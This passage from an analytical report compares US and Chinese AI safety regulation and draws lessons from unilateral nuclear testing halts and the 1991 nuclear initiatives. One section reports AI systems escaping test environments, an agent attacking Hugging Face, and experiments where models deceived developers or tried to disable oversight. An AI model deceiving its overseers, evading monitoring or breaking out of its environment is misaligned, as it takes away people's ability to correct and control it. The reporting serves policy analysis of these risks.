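Zhang and colleagues examined whether company safety frameworks could fit into this system. They read Chinese regulations and voluntary commitments alongside the EU's code of practice, American state laws and company frameworks, and matched the elements of a framework to the four phases. Suppose a developer decides in advance to restrict any model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Writing that rule is part of prevention, and testing each new model against it is part of monitoring. If a model turns out to have that ability, the developer cuts off access during the response phase and revises the rule during recovery.

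They found the closest match in the first two phases. They propose that China require developers to write a safety framework before filing, and that it add tests for catastrophic risks to the existing security assessment. They concede that such frameworks work badly against dangers nobody has foreseen and depend on good tests and honest companies.

The study proposes future borrowing. It shows that the two approaches are compatible, but not that one came from the other. The authors, several of whom work at Chinese universities, describe other countries as "independently reaching similar conclusions".

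Similarities between the two countries' rules can be misleading. One paper defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and notes that this is consistent with both SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. But the Chinese plan dates from 2024, before SB 53, and concerns events such as floods and earthquakes, so the similar scale is almost certainly a coincidence.

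### Learning from escaped models

China began to tighten its approach to AI agents after domestic problems. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that misleading instructions or poor configuration could lead the agent to act without authorisation. In March the national cybersecurity response team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user and delete emails or vital production data. Regulators restricted the agent's use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

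China's policy on agents, which refers to "operational loss of control", followed in May. Chinese regulators had already seen the danger in their own offices. OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until July, so that incident cannot explain the policy.

The July attack probably influenced version 3.0 of the TC260 Framework. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on 21 July. TC260 published version 3.0 less than eight weeks later, on 14 September, with a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour". TC260 attributes the cases there to industry reports and names no company, but one case closely resembles the attack. A second box covers agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own and again mentions escapes from test environments.

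The other behaviours in the first box also have precedents in American research. Singer recounts that by the end of 2024, Anthropic and Redwood Research had caught the model Claude deceiving its developer in 12 percent of cases in one experiment. OpenAI's o1 had tried to disable its oversight in 5 percent of cases. American developers published these embarrassing results, and Chinese standards writers could use them without experiencing the failures themselves.

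Other Chinese warnings also drew on American systems. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, published an English translation of a text that retells the Hugging Face attack as a cautionary tale and warns readers that their phones and computers could be next. The Standard reports that the day before version 3.0 came out, China's state security minister wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. He was worried about what American models might do to China, which is different from learning how America regulates them.

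Chinese models have failed in similar ways. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers in the same report. Chinese officials would therefore have had reason to write about escapes even if OpenAI had said nothing.

In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese state television report, the law scholar Wen Yuheng gives a technical explanation for the emphasis on agents. He says that since late 2025 AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that its actions online now have effects in the physical world. This supports the view that the two countries address agents mainly because each responded separately to the same technical change, while some of the examples came from learning from American incidents.

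New versions come out every September, so the timing of version 3.0 does not show that it was a more direct reply to the United States. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry pointed to version 3.0 on 15 September, when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers and executives. Given the annual schedule, the ministry used a document that happened to be ready.

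### Common sources

Both countries could also have drawn on the same third-party sources. A likely one is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, and the Chinese scientists Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The report could have influenced SB 53 and the later TC260 Frameworks, but not TC260's technical document of February 2024, which already mentioned self-copying AI and biological and chemical weapons.

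That document also came before any of the three American state laws. It followed the Bletchley summit by three months, so its drafters may have taken the list of dangers from there. But Chinese officials' ethical norms from 2021, long before the summit, had already called for AI to remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the body that drafted those norms, and Chinese and Western scientists were already in contact, so the early date does not prove that the idea arose separately.

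The European Union's influence is hard to separate from that of the companies. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers for safety frameworks that cover much the same risks as SB 53, which California's governor signed two months later. But Zhang and colleagues trace both the code and SB 53 to frameworks that companies had already written. American and Chinese documents resemble each other on safety frameworks partly because both trace back to Anthropic's 2023 policy.

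Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of borrowing than shared broad topics. Anyone who thinks about AI catastrophes will probably list biological weapons, but there is no technical reason that a threshold must be 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order used that number and California kept it, whereas the European Union chose 10²⁵. If the TC260 Framework does include a reference point of about 10²⁶, as the GCSP article reports, the number probably came from the United States. It may have reached China indirectly, since South Korea's rules include a similar number.

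Coercion explains very little of the resemblance. The United States could pressure China through its chip export controls, but it has used them mainly to limit China's access to computing power, not to obtain safety rules. In version 3.0, TC260 lists export controls among the inherent risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, calls this the most notable clause and concludes that China counts American technology controls among the dangers of AI.

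### Influence from China to the United States

China influences American AI policy most clearly through competition. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to 世界新聞網's *因應AI風險 專家：關鍵在建構防禦又不拖慢創新*, a Chinese-language news report. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the reporter that officials did not want to burden American open-source developers with requirements that their Chinese competitors would never face.

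That is an analyst's reading of the decision. He gave a second reason, unrelated to China, which is that it is hard to define a new release of an open-source model or to tell where a particular ability came from. He thought officials might reconsider if open models kept catching up with closed ones. If he is right about the first reason, Chinese competition reduced testing in the United States.

There is little sign that American legislators learned from Chinese law. China was the first country to adopt binding AI rules, but legal scholars cited by Zhang and colleagues say these rules have received "comparatively little notice" abroad. New York's disclosure statement for developers somewhat resembles a Chinese filing, but registering with an official is a common requirement, so the resemblance doesn't prove that New York borrowed from China. Legislative staff may have read Chinese rules without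 mentioning it, so some influence could have gone unrecorded.

### Borrowed, independent or undetermined

| Feature | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese industry commitments | Borrowed | Some wording identical to the Seoul text of seven months earlier |
| CnAISDA | Borrowed in form | Its founders compared it to foreign institutes, but it does not test models |
| Shanghai yellow and red lines | Borrowed | Same structure as the Seoul commitments, with American tests |
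| 10²⁶ reference point in the TC260 Framework | Probably borrowed | An arbitrary number that Washington used first |
| Chinese filing and content tests | Independently reached | They grew out of China's existing controls on online content |
| Chinese emergency planning and incident reports | Independently reached | They extend older disaster and cybersecurity systems |
| Chinese policy on agents | Mostly independent | It followed the OpenClaw warnings and preceded the Hugging Face attack |
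| Escape cases in Framework 3.0 | Borrowed facts | They match incidents and experiments that American developers disclosed |
| Chinese guidance on weapons and loss of control | Undetermined | Chinese concern is old, but international contact is too |
| Safety frameworks in American state laws | Borrowed, but not from China | They turn American companies' own practice into law |
| American exemption for open-weight models | Undetermined | Chinese competition is one of two plausible reasons |

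Most of the features China has so far borrowed from abroad are voluntary commitments by experts and companies, while its legally binding rules were mainly developed in China.

### Why borrowing is not mutual restraint

A government may copy another's rule without making its own restraint depend on the other's. For example, a town may copy its neighbour's fire code to prevent fires. If the neighbour then repeals the code, the town has no reason to do the same, because its own houses are as flammable as before. If the two towns were implicitly coordinating, the neighbour's repeal would give the town a reason to repeal its own code.

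China's behaviour in 2025 looks more like independent policymaking than implicit coordination. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January, and the director of the American safety institute resigned soon afterwards. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. China launched its counterpart to the American institute at the same summit, and in September the standards committee TC260 expanded its guidance on catastrophic risks. If China had been matching American restraint, it would have had good reason to wait.

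This is a weak test, because neither step placed much of a burden on China. CnAISDA places no limits on developers, and the TC260 Framework is not binding. China may also have seen a chance to lead international discussions as the United States withdrew, in which case competition for influence encouraged it to do more. A burdensome Chinese rule that stayed in place after the United States pulled back would be stronger evidence that China acts for its own reasons.

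Anthropic's policy is an example of restraint that depends on what other developers do. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that one developer gains little by stopping if the rest carry on. A Chinese company that had copied the idea of thresholds because it found them useful could keep them whatever other developers did.

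Singer and colleagues describe the spread of safety ideas as an informal pathway to coordination, but they use "coordination" loosely to mean "parallel evolution guided by common technical understanding", in which each country adopts what serves its own interests. That can make both countries safer without either holding back for the other's sake.

Borrowing may still make later coordination easier. If developers in both countries test their models with the same biology questions, an American official can interpret a Chinese model's score. But the official needs access to the score, and a Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

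## What did unilateral halts to nuclear testing achieve?

Nuclear testing offers the longest record of rivals holding back without an agreement. Governments tested weapons to prove new designs and check old ones, but between 1958 and 1996 they repeatedly stopped unilaterally. The 1958 halt ended in a burst of Soviet tests. President Kennedy's 1963 offer helped produce a treaty in less than two months. The United States refused to match the Soviet halt of 1985. The halts of the 1990s, including one that began as a US statute, have lasted about thirty years, but since October 2025 US officials have openly discussed ending theirs.

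### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its most extensive test series so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on other nuclear powers to do the same. It kept the right to resume if they did not. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Eisenhower complained that the Soviet government had put its promise in "bold headlines" and the exception in "small type". The United States was about to begin a long-planned series of its own, so a halt at that moment would have been a large sacrifice for it and a small one for the Soviet Union. The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn.

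A second attempt began that summer, when Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that it was technically possible to police a test ban. On 22 August, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop US testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. The United States might then renew the halt year by year if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. Britain made a similar offer.

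Officials thought about how the halt would look. At a White House meeting that month, someone suggested shortening it to nine months. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the drawback was that the United States would seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready.

Talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the tests freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold off "for the time being" and reconsider if the Soviets did not stop soon, which they did. If he had treated the first breach as final, the moratorium would have lasted less than a week.

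Nobody built the inspection system, so each side relied on its own seismometers and on aircraft that collected radioactive dust. These could detect explosions in the open air but might miss small ones underground. In 1959 American physicists also worked out how to hide an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, so that less energy passes into the surrounding rock and the seismic signal is weaker. The accusations against China today centre on this method, called decoupling.

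The promises became looser with time. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. *Time* reported that both were uneasy because the halt delayed work on compact weapons with less fallout. The Soviet government then promised not to test unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse at the end of the year in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, which left the United States free to test and promised only that it would announce any resumption beforehand. The halt nevertheless continued for another twenty months, and Schelling used this unwritten phase as his example of arms control without an agreement.

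On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new atmospheric series. Western instruments easily detected the Soviet tests but could not detect the preparations that gave the Soviet Union its head start.

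### Kennedy's offer of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He said this declaration was no substitute for a treaty. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow.

Khrushchev replied on 2 July by accepting a partial ban he had earlier rejected, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators began work on 15 July and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days later. It came into force in October.

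Leaving out underground tests avoided the hardest question, which was how many on-site inspections to allow. The United States had wanted at least seven a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris across borders, so neither side needed inspectors to detect one.

The offer also required little sacrifice, because both countries had just completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could keep developing weapons through underground tests. In the United States, parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

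It is hard to say how much the unilateral pledge contributed to the agreement. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had already given both leaders a reason to want one. The speech probably sped up the agreement by showing that Kennedy would accept a limit before anything was signed. Osgood counted this trial between states as evidence for his method.

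The treaty protected public health much more than it slowed the arms race. American tests at the Nevada site numbered 928, and 828 of them were underground, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

### The Soviet Union stops alone, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to all Soviet tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. President Reagan refused. His administration argued that it needed tests to keep American weapons reliable, that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, and that nobody could verify a complete ban. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion.

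Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. He then warned that the Soviet Union would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, ending a halt of almost 19 months.

Gorbachev had followed most of Osgood's advice, including the rule to persist for a long time even without a response. But he could not use this method to persuade a government that wanted to keep testing for its own reasons.

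The halt weakened the American argument about verification. Under a May 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American seismologists began recording in Kazakhstan that July. They eventually operated three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. With no nuclear explosions to record, they measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, and later recorded chemical explosions of only 10 to 20 tonnes. High-frequency waves travelled unusually well, which suggested that stations close to a test site could detect much smaller tests than distant ones.

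The stations were a limited check on the Soviet Union. They depended on its permission, and when testing resumed, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during Soviet tests. But a private group had placed foreign instruments near a secret military site, something the two governments had failed to arrange in almost thirty years of talks.

Some American legislators wanted to respond. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit, but House leaders dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October. The Congressional Record's entry for the *Mutual Nuclear Warhead Testing Moratorium Act* lists two more bills from early 1987, one of which reached the Senate the day after the American test.

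The governments themselves turned to verification. According to *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles by specialists from Arms Control Wonk, arguments over Soviet cheating had stalled a 1974 treaty in the Senate. That treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

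### How Congress stopped American tests by law

Gorbachev announced another testing halt in October 1991, and Russia kept it after the Soviet Union broke up. France stopped testing in April 1992. Congress was then considering a spending bill for energy and water projects that also funded nuclear tests. The House version banned tests for a year unless the former Soviet Union carried one out, as Senator Johnston explained in the Congressional Record. Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell proposed a longer plan, which became section 507 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992).

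Section 507 allowed the government to spend money on a nuclear test only if the test met its conditions, which changed over time:

- From October 1992 until the end of June 1993, no underground tests at all.
- After that, at most 15 tests up to September 1996 and no more than five in each reporting period. Nearly all had to serve the safety of warheads, and Congress had 90 days to block each year's plan.
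- After 30 September 1996, no underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

The president also had to send Congress a schedule for resuming talks with Russia and a plan for a multilateral ban by the same September date. The American halt was therefore meant to help produce an international one.

The senators' first draft had no exception for foreign tests, but Congress added one before passing the bill. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), President George H. W. Bush called the resulting provision, section 507, "highly objectionable", partly because it made American testing "dependent on actions by another country". He signed the bill because it contained other things he wanted, including money for a giant particle accelerator. He promised to seek new legislation but lost the election a month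 later.

The law is one of the clearest examples of conditional restraint because it named the foreign conduct that would end the American halt. The president objected to it for that reason, and his public opposition also gave Russian officials good reason to think the limit was real.

But Congress chose a poor condition for lifting the ban. Any foreign state could end it by testing, even if its arsenal was small and its test had little to do with American security. On the plain wording, the prohibition ended when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and nothing in the section restores it. Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 6121* shows that the sentence is still in the US Code, but for almost three decades the American halt has depended mainly on presidents' decisions.

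Neither California's SB 53 nor China's Interim Measures on generative AI has a clause of this kind. The 1992 law also had an easier task, because the federal government carried out every American test and depended on Congress for the money. AI rules have to restrain private companies with their own funds.

### How the other nuclear powers responded

President Clinton chose not to use the 15 permitted tests. In *The President's Radio Address*, Clinton (1993) acknowledged that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but he judged that the drawbacks outweighed them because American tests would ensure that other nations resumed theirs. He extended the halt until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests", and said that if one did, he would prepare to test and ask Congress for approval.

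China tested three months later, although more than 20 countries had urged it not to. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993), Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to prepare to test in 1994. His final decision would depend on factors including China's response, the treaty talks and the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He never ordered a test, even though China kept testing and France broke its own halt with six tests in 1995 and 1996.

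Clinton weakened his threat by tolerating these breaches, but he kept the wider set of halts in place. Russia did not resume testing, and Britain could not, because it used the American site in Nevada. If the United States had tested in reply to China, Russia and Britain might have resumed testing too, and the treaty might have been lost.

China conducted its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium from the next day. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature that September. China had kept testing for almost four years after the American halt, and stopped when its test programme was complete and a treaty was near. The American example may have helped make the treaty possible, but it did not by itself stop Chinese testing.

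The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China and Russia. But all three countries signed it and have declared moratoria. Lynn Rusten, an arms control specialist, calls the result a de facto global moratorium. Rusten notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026) that Russian officials have consistently promised to keep their halt for as long as the United States keeps its own.

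Reciprocity can also weaken restraint. Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, and its officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### Accusations of secret tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, without saying which tests he meant. Within days his energy secretary said that they would involve no nuclear explosions. President Putin told his military to prepare options for Russian tests in case the United States tested first. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's foreign ministry denied that China was testing secretly and said it was keeping its moratorium.

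The accusations became specific on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it from seismic monitoring. He also said China had prepared tests with yields of several hundred tonnes. China called the claims "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to test.

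Public evidence does not settle the matter. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, but both events were far smaller, so the organisation that runs it could not establish their cause. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the signal looked like a single explosion, not mining or an earthquake. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, checked public seismic data and found no sign of an explosive test near China's test site, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

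Decoupling makes small tests much harder to detect. In a 1966 American experiment in a salt cavity, it weakened the signal about seventyfold. With that reduction, a 300-tonne explosion would look like one of about four tonnes, smaller than the chemical explosions that the Americans recorded in Kazakhstan from much closer stations. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such disputes, but only once it is in force.

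There is also disagreement about what counts as a test. The United States applies a zero-yield standard, which forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction. The standard allows "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of one, and of which the United States had carried out 34 by May 2024. The treaty does not define an explosion, and Lewis told NPR that Russia and China may believe it permits very small chain reactions. The United States was itself less strict during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments that released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and the government did not count them as tests.

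The United States has not yet responded with a test. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that foreign testing put the country at an "intolerable disadvantage", but that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. The Congressional Research Service reports that preparing an underground test would take 24 to 36 months under long-standing policy.

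In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been questioning China in quiet talks about suspected nuclear tests, as relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel on 30 September to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test. Such experiments can also cause suspicion, because from a distance they look like activity at a nuclear test site. Russia questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024.

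### Why some halts lasted

| Halt | Line | Detection from outside | Cost of waiting | Domestic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | All tests | Good in the air, poor underground | High for weapons designers on both sides | Divided in Washington |
| 1963 | Tests in the open only | Very good | Low, because underground tests continued | Strong |
| 1985–87 | All tests | Improving, with Soviet consent | High in Reagan's view | Split between president and House |
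| Since the 1990s | All explosions, disputed near zero | Good above about 500 tonnes | Low for the United States, higher for China | Strong, now contested |

A clear limit on testing mattered most when each side could observe whether the other had crossed it. This was possible with a halt to open-air tests. A halt to tests with any nuclear yield is just as clear on paper, but instruments outside a country cannot show whether a small experiment crossed the limit. Rusten proposes neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether an experiment set off a chain reaction. Installing them would require each government's consent but no treaty.

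Where detection was weak, it was also slow. If DiNanno is right that China conducted a nuclear test in 2020, the United States took more than five and a half years to accuse it publicly, and China may have expected no response.

How much a government would lose by not testing seems to explain its restraint better than whether it can detect other countries' tests. Reagan kept testing despite better seismology because he wanted the tests. American governments since 1992 have wanted them much less. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests and has powerful computers to simulate more. Officials have certified every year since 1996 that they need no explosive tests to keep the arsenal reliable. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that renewed testing would mainly help Russia and China to catch up. Much of the American restraint could therefore be independent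 of what rivals do. But the fear that rivals would test if the United States did is also a reason to hold back, and Clinton gave it as his reason in 1993.

This explanation fits China less well. China has far less test data than the United States, and Rusten thinks it has more to gain from a general return to testing. She still considers China extremely unlikely to resume testing first while the United States and Russia refrain. If she is right, China refrains partly because they do.

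Domestic support decided when halts began and made them harder to end. Congress imposed the 1992 law on an unwilling president, and legislators introduced bills to block new tests within days of Trump's announcement. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, cites a 2024 survey in which 75 percent of Americans supported the global moratorium. The Soviet government faced no such opposition in 1961 and could prepare its tests without a public debate that would have warned the other side.

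## How did the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives work without a treaty?

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were announcements in 1991 and 1992 in which American, Soviet and Russian presidents said they would give up thousands of nuclear weapons, without signing an agreement. President George H. W. Bush made the first on 27 September 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. The cuts were mainly to tactical weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonproliferation organisation, says perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn from service and calls these the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how many of its promised cuts Moscow carried out.

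### Three weeks in September

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but it made American officials worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 5 September Bush asked his senior advisers for new ideas on nuclear weapons, and he announced the resulting initiatives 22 days later. By comparison, START, the treaty on long-range weapons that he and Gorbachev had signed in July, had taken almost a decade to negotiate.

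Susan Koch, who worked on arms control for Bush's National Security Council and later wrote a case study for the US National Defense University, attributes the speed partly to how few people took part. Some ideas were also older than the coup. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already proposed eliminating nuclear artillery but met resistance in the Pentagon. Young (2016), in *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, quotes Koch's judgement that the first announcement was "unprecedented" in its scope and scale.

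Moscow received only a few hours' notice. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, Bush's letters reached selected heads of government on the morning of the speech. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev, who had already asked his defence and foreign ministries for a preliminary analysis, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991). Gorbachev checked that he had understood: "you are doing this unilaterally, and you call on us to consider our steps". Bush said that was correct. Gorbachev said he could respond only in principle, but positively, and agreed that Bush could tell the public to expect a positive response.

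### Why Washington did not wait for an answer

Bush did not make the main American cuts depend on a Soviet reply. According to Koch, only the proposals for US-Soviet talks and the proposal for a formal agreement on long-range missiles required reciprocity. In *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, Bush (1991) said he expected "equally bold steps" from the Soviet side. He said that if they did not come, the two countries would have lost a historic opportunity, but he did not threaten to bring the weapons back.

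The weapons had lost most of their purpose. The United States had put nuclear artillery in Europe to stop a Soviet invasion, which Bush no longer considered a realistic threat. The shells had such a short range that many would have exploded in Germany or in countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. Bush had cancelled the modernisation of these weapons the year before, and NATO had agreed to propose eliminating nuclear artillery from Europe through talks. He now argued that talks would only delay the weapons' removal.

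The White House also faced domestic and allied pressure. A senior official there told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the announcement was "getting ahead of the curve", because Congress and European governments were starting to demand a response to the Soviet Union's decline.

Bush kept the weapons he valued most. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* pointed out that his proposal did not touch the Trident submarines, one of which could destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities within half an hour. In the speech announcing the proposal, he also asked Congress to fully fund the B-2 bomber and missile defences.

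### What each side promised

The table is based on Bush's speech and the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. In January 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, reaffirmed Gorbachev's promises and added to them.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
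| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines | Reaffirmed |
| Air-defence warheads | None left to give up | Put in central storage; destroy a portion | Destroy half |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all; destroy many and store the rest | Remove all to central storage | Destroy a third of the sea-based weapons |
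| Bombs and missiles for other aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Store them if the United States does the same | Destroy half; store the rest if the United States reciprocates |

The two presidents also reduced the readiness of their long-range forces. Bush took all strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011), and cancelled several new missiles. Gorbachev took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. He also promised to cut strategic warheads to 5,000 under START's counting rules, below the treaty's limit of 6,000.

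Bush suggested how Moscow could respond to some of his steps, and he did not always ask for the same step in return. He stood down American bombers, for example, and asked the Soviet Union to keep its mobile missiles in their garrisons. The two countries had built different forces, so identical steps would often have made little sense.

### Talks that were not negotiations

On 6 October, the day after Gorbachev's reply, American and Soviet officials met in Moscow to work out what the two announcements meant. Reginald Bartholomew, who led the American delegation, said he did not want to negotiate over unilateral measures, only to understand "their practical substance". According to the Soviet minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), Bartholomew asked whether the Soviet Union would keep any nuclear warheads for surface-to-surface missiles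 below intercontinental range. Alexei Obukhov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, confirmed that it would keep none. Obukhov asked the same question about American artillery and missiles and got the same answer.

Bartholomew also said that the United States would regularly tell the Soviet side when and how it was destroying the weapons, and that he assumed Moscow would do the same. The promise did not include a right to inspect.

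The method soon reached its limits. Obukhov proposed that both countries destroy all tactical naval weapons and put their aircraft bombs in central storage. Bartholomew found the second idea intriguing but expected the Pentagon to be unhappy with it. The National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991) shows that the next day the Americans also declined to join Gorbachev's new halt to nuclear testing.

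Each government was willing to give up the weapons it needed least but wanted cuts in those the other needed most. The sharpest disagreement was over Bush's proposal to abolish land-based missiles with several warheads. These made up much of the Soviet strategic force, while the United States had twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union on submarines and three times as many on bombers. General Ladygin of the Soviet delegation calculated that the proposal would turn rough equality in strategic warheads into a two-to-one American lead.

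Bush made a new offer in his State of the Union address of 28 January 1992. He would cut the American arsenal nearly in half if Russia and the other former Soviet republics did the same and scrapped all their multiple-warhead land missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Would Cut Warheads by Half if Ex-Soviets Do So* (1992). He also ended or capped several weapons programmes without conditions. Yeltsin announced his own cuts the next day. In January 1993 the two presidents signed START II, a treaty that banned multiple-warhead land missiles. It never came into force, so that part of the bargain did worse than much of what the presidents had announced without a treaty.

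### The price of having no treaty

The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003. The Arms Control Association counts about 2,000 ground-launched weapons among those destroyed. The total American stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994.

The best-documented success on the Soviet side was bringing tactical nuclear weapons back to Russia. In December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return theirs by July 1992, and they met that deadline. The National Security Archive (2016) argues that without the exchange between Bush and Gorbachev, hundreds or thousands of warheads would have been scattered across more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union broke up.

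It is much harder to say how many weapons Russia destroyed, because the two governments never agreed on how many there were at the start. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. In a paper from that November, excerpted in the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, the CIA expected Gorbachev's plan to destroy or store almost 75 percent of them. That would leave about 3,000 weapons with the troops on the low estimate and more than 5,400 on the high one. If an American analyst had later found 4,000 weapons still with the troops, the analyst could not have said whether Russia had done more or less than the CIA expected.

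Even the long-range cuts had this problem. The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, taken from another CIA paper, reports that the 503 missiles included some that the Soviet Union had already deactivated. Most of the 503 were RS-10s, a type from the 1960s.

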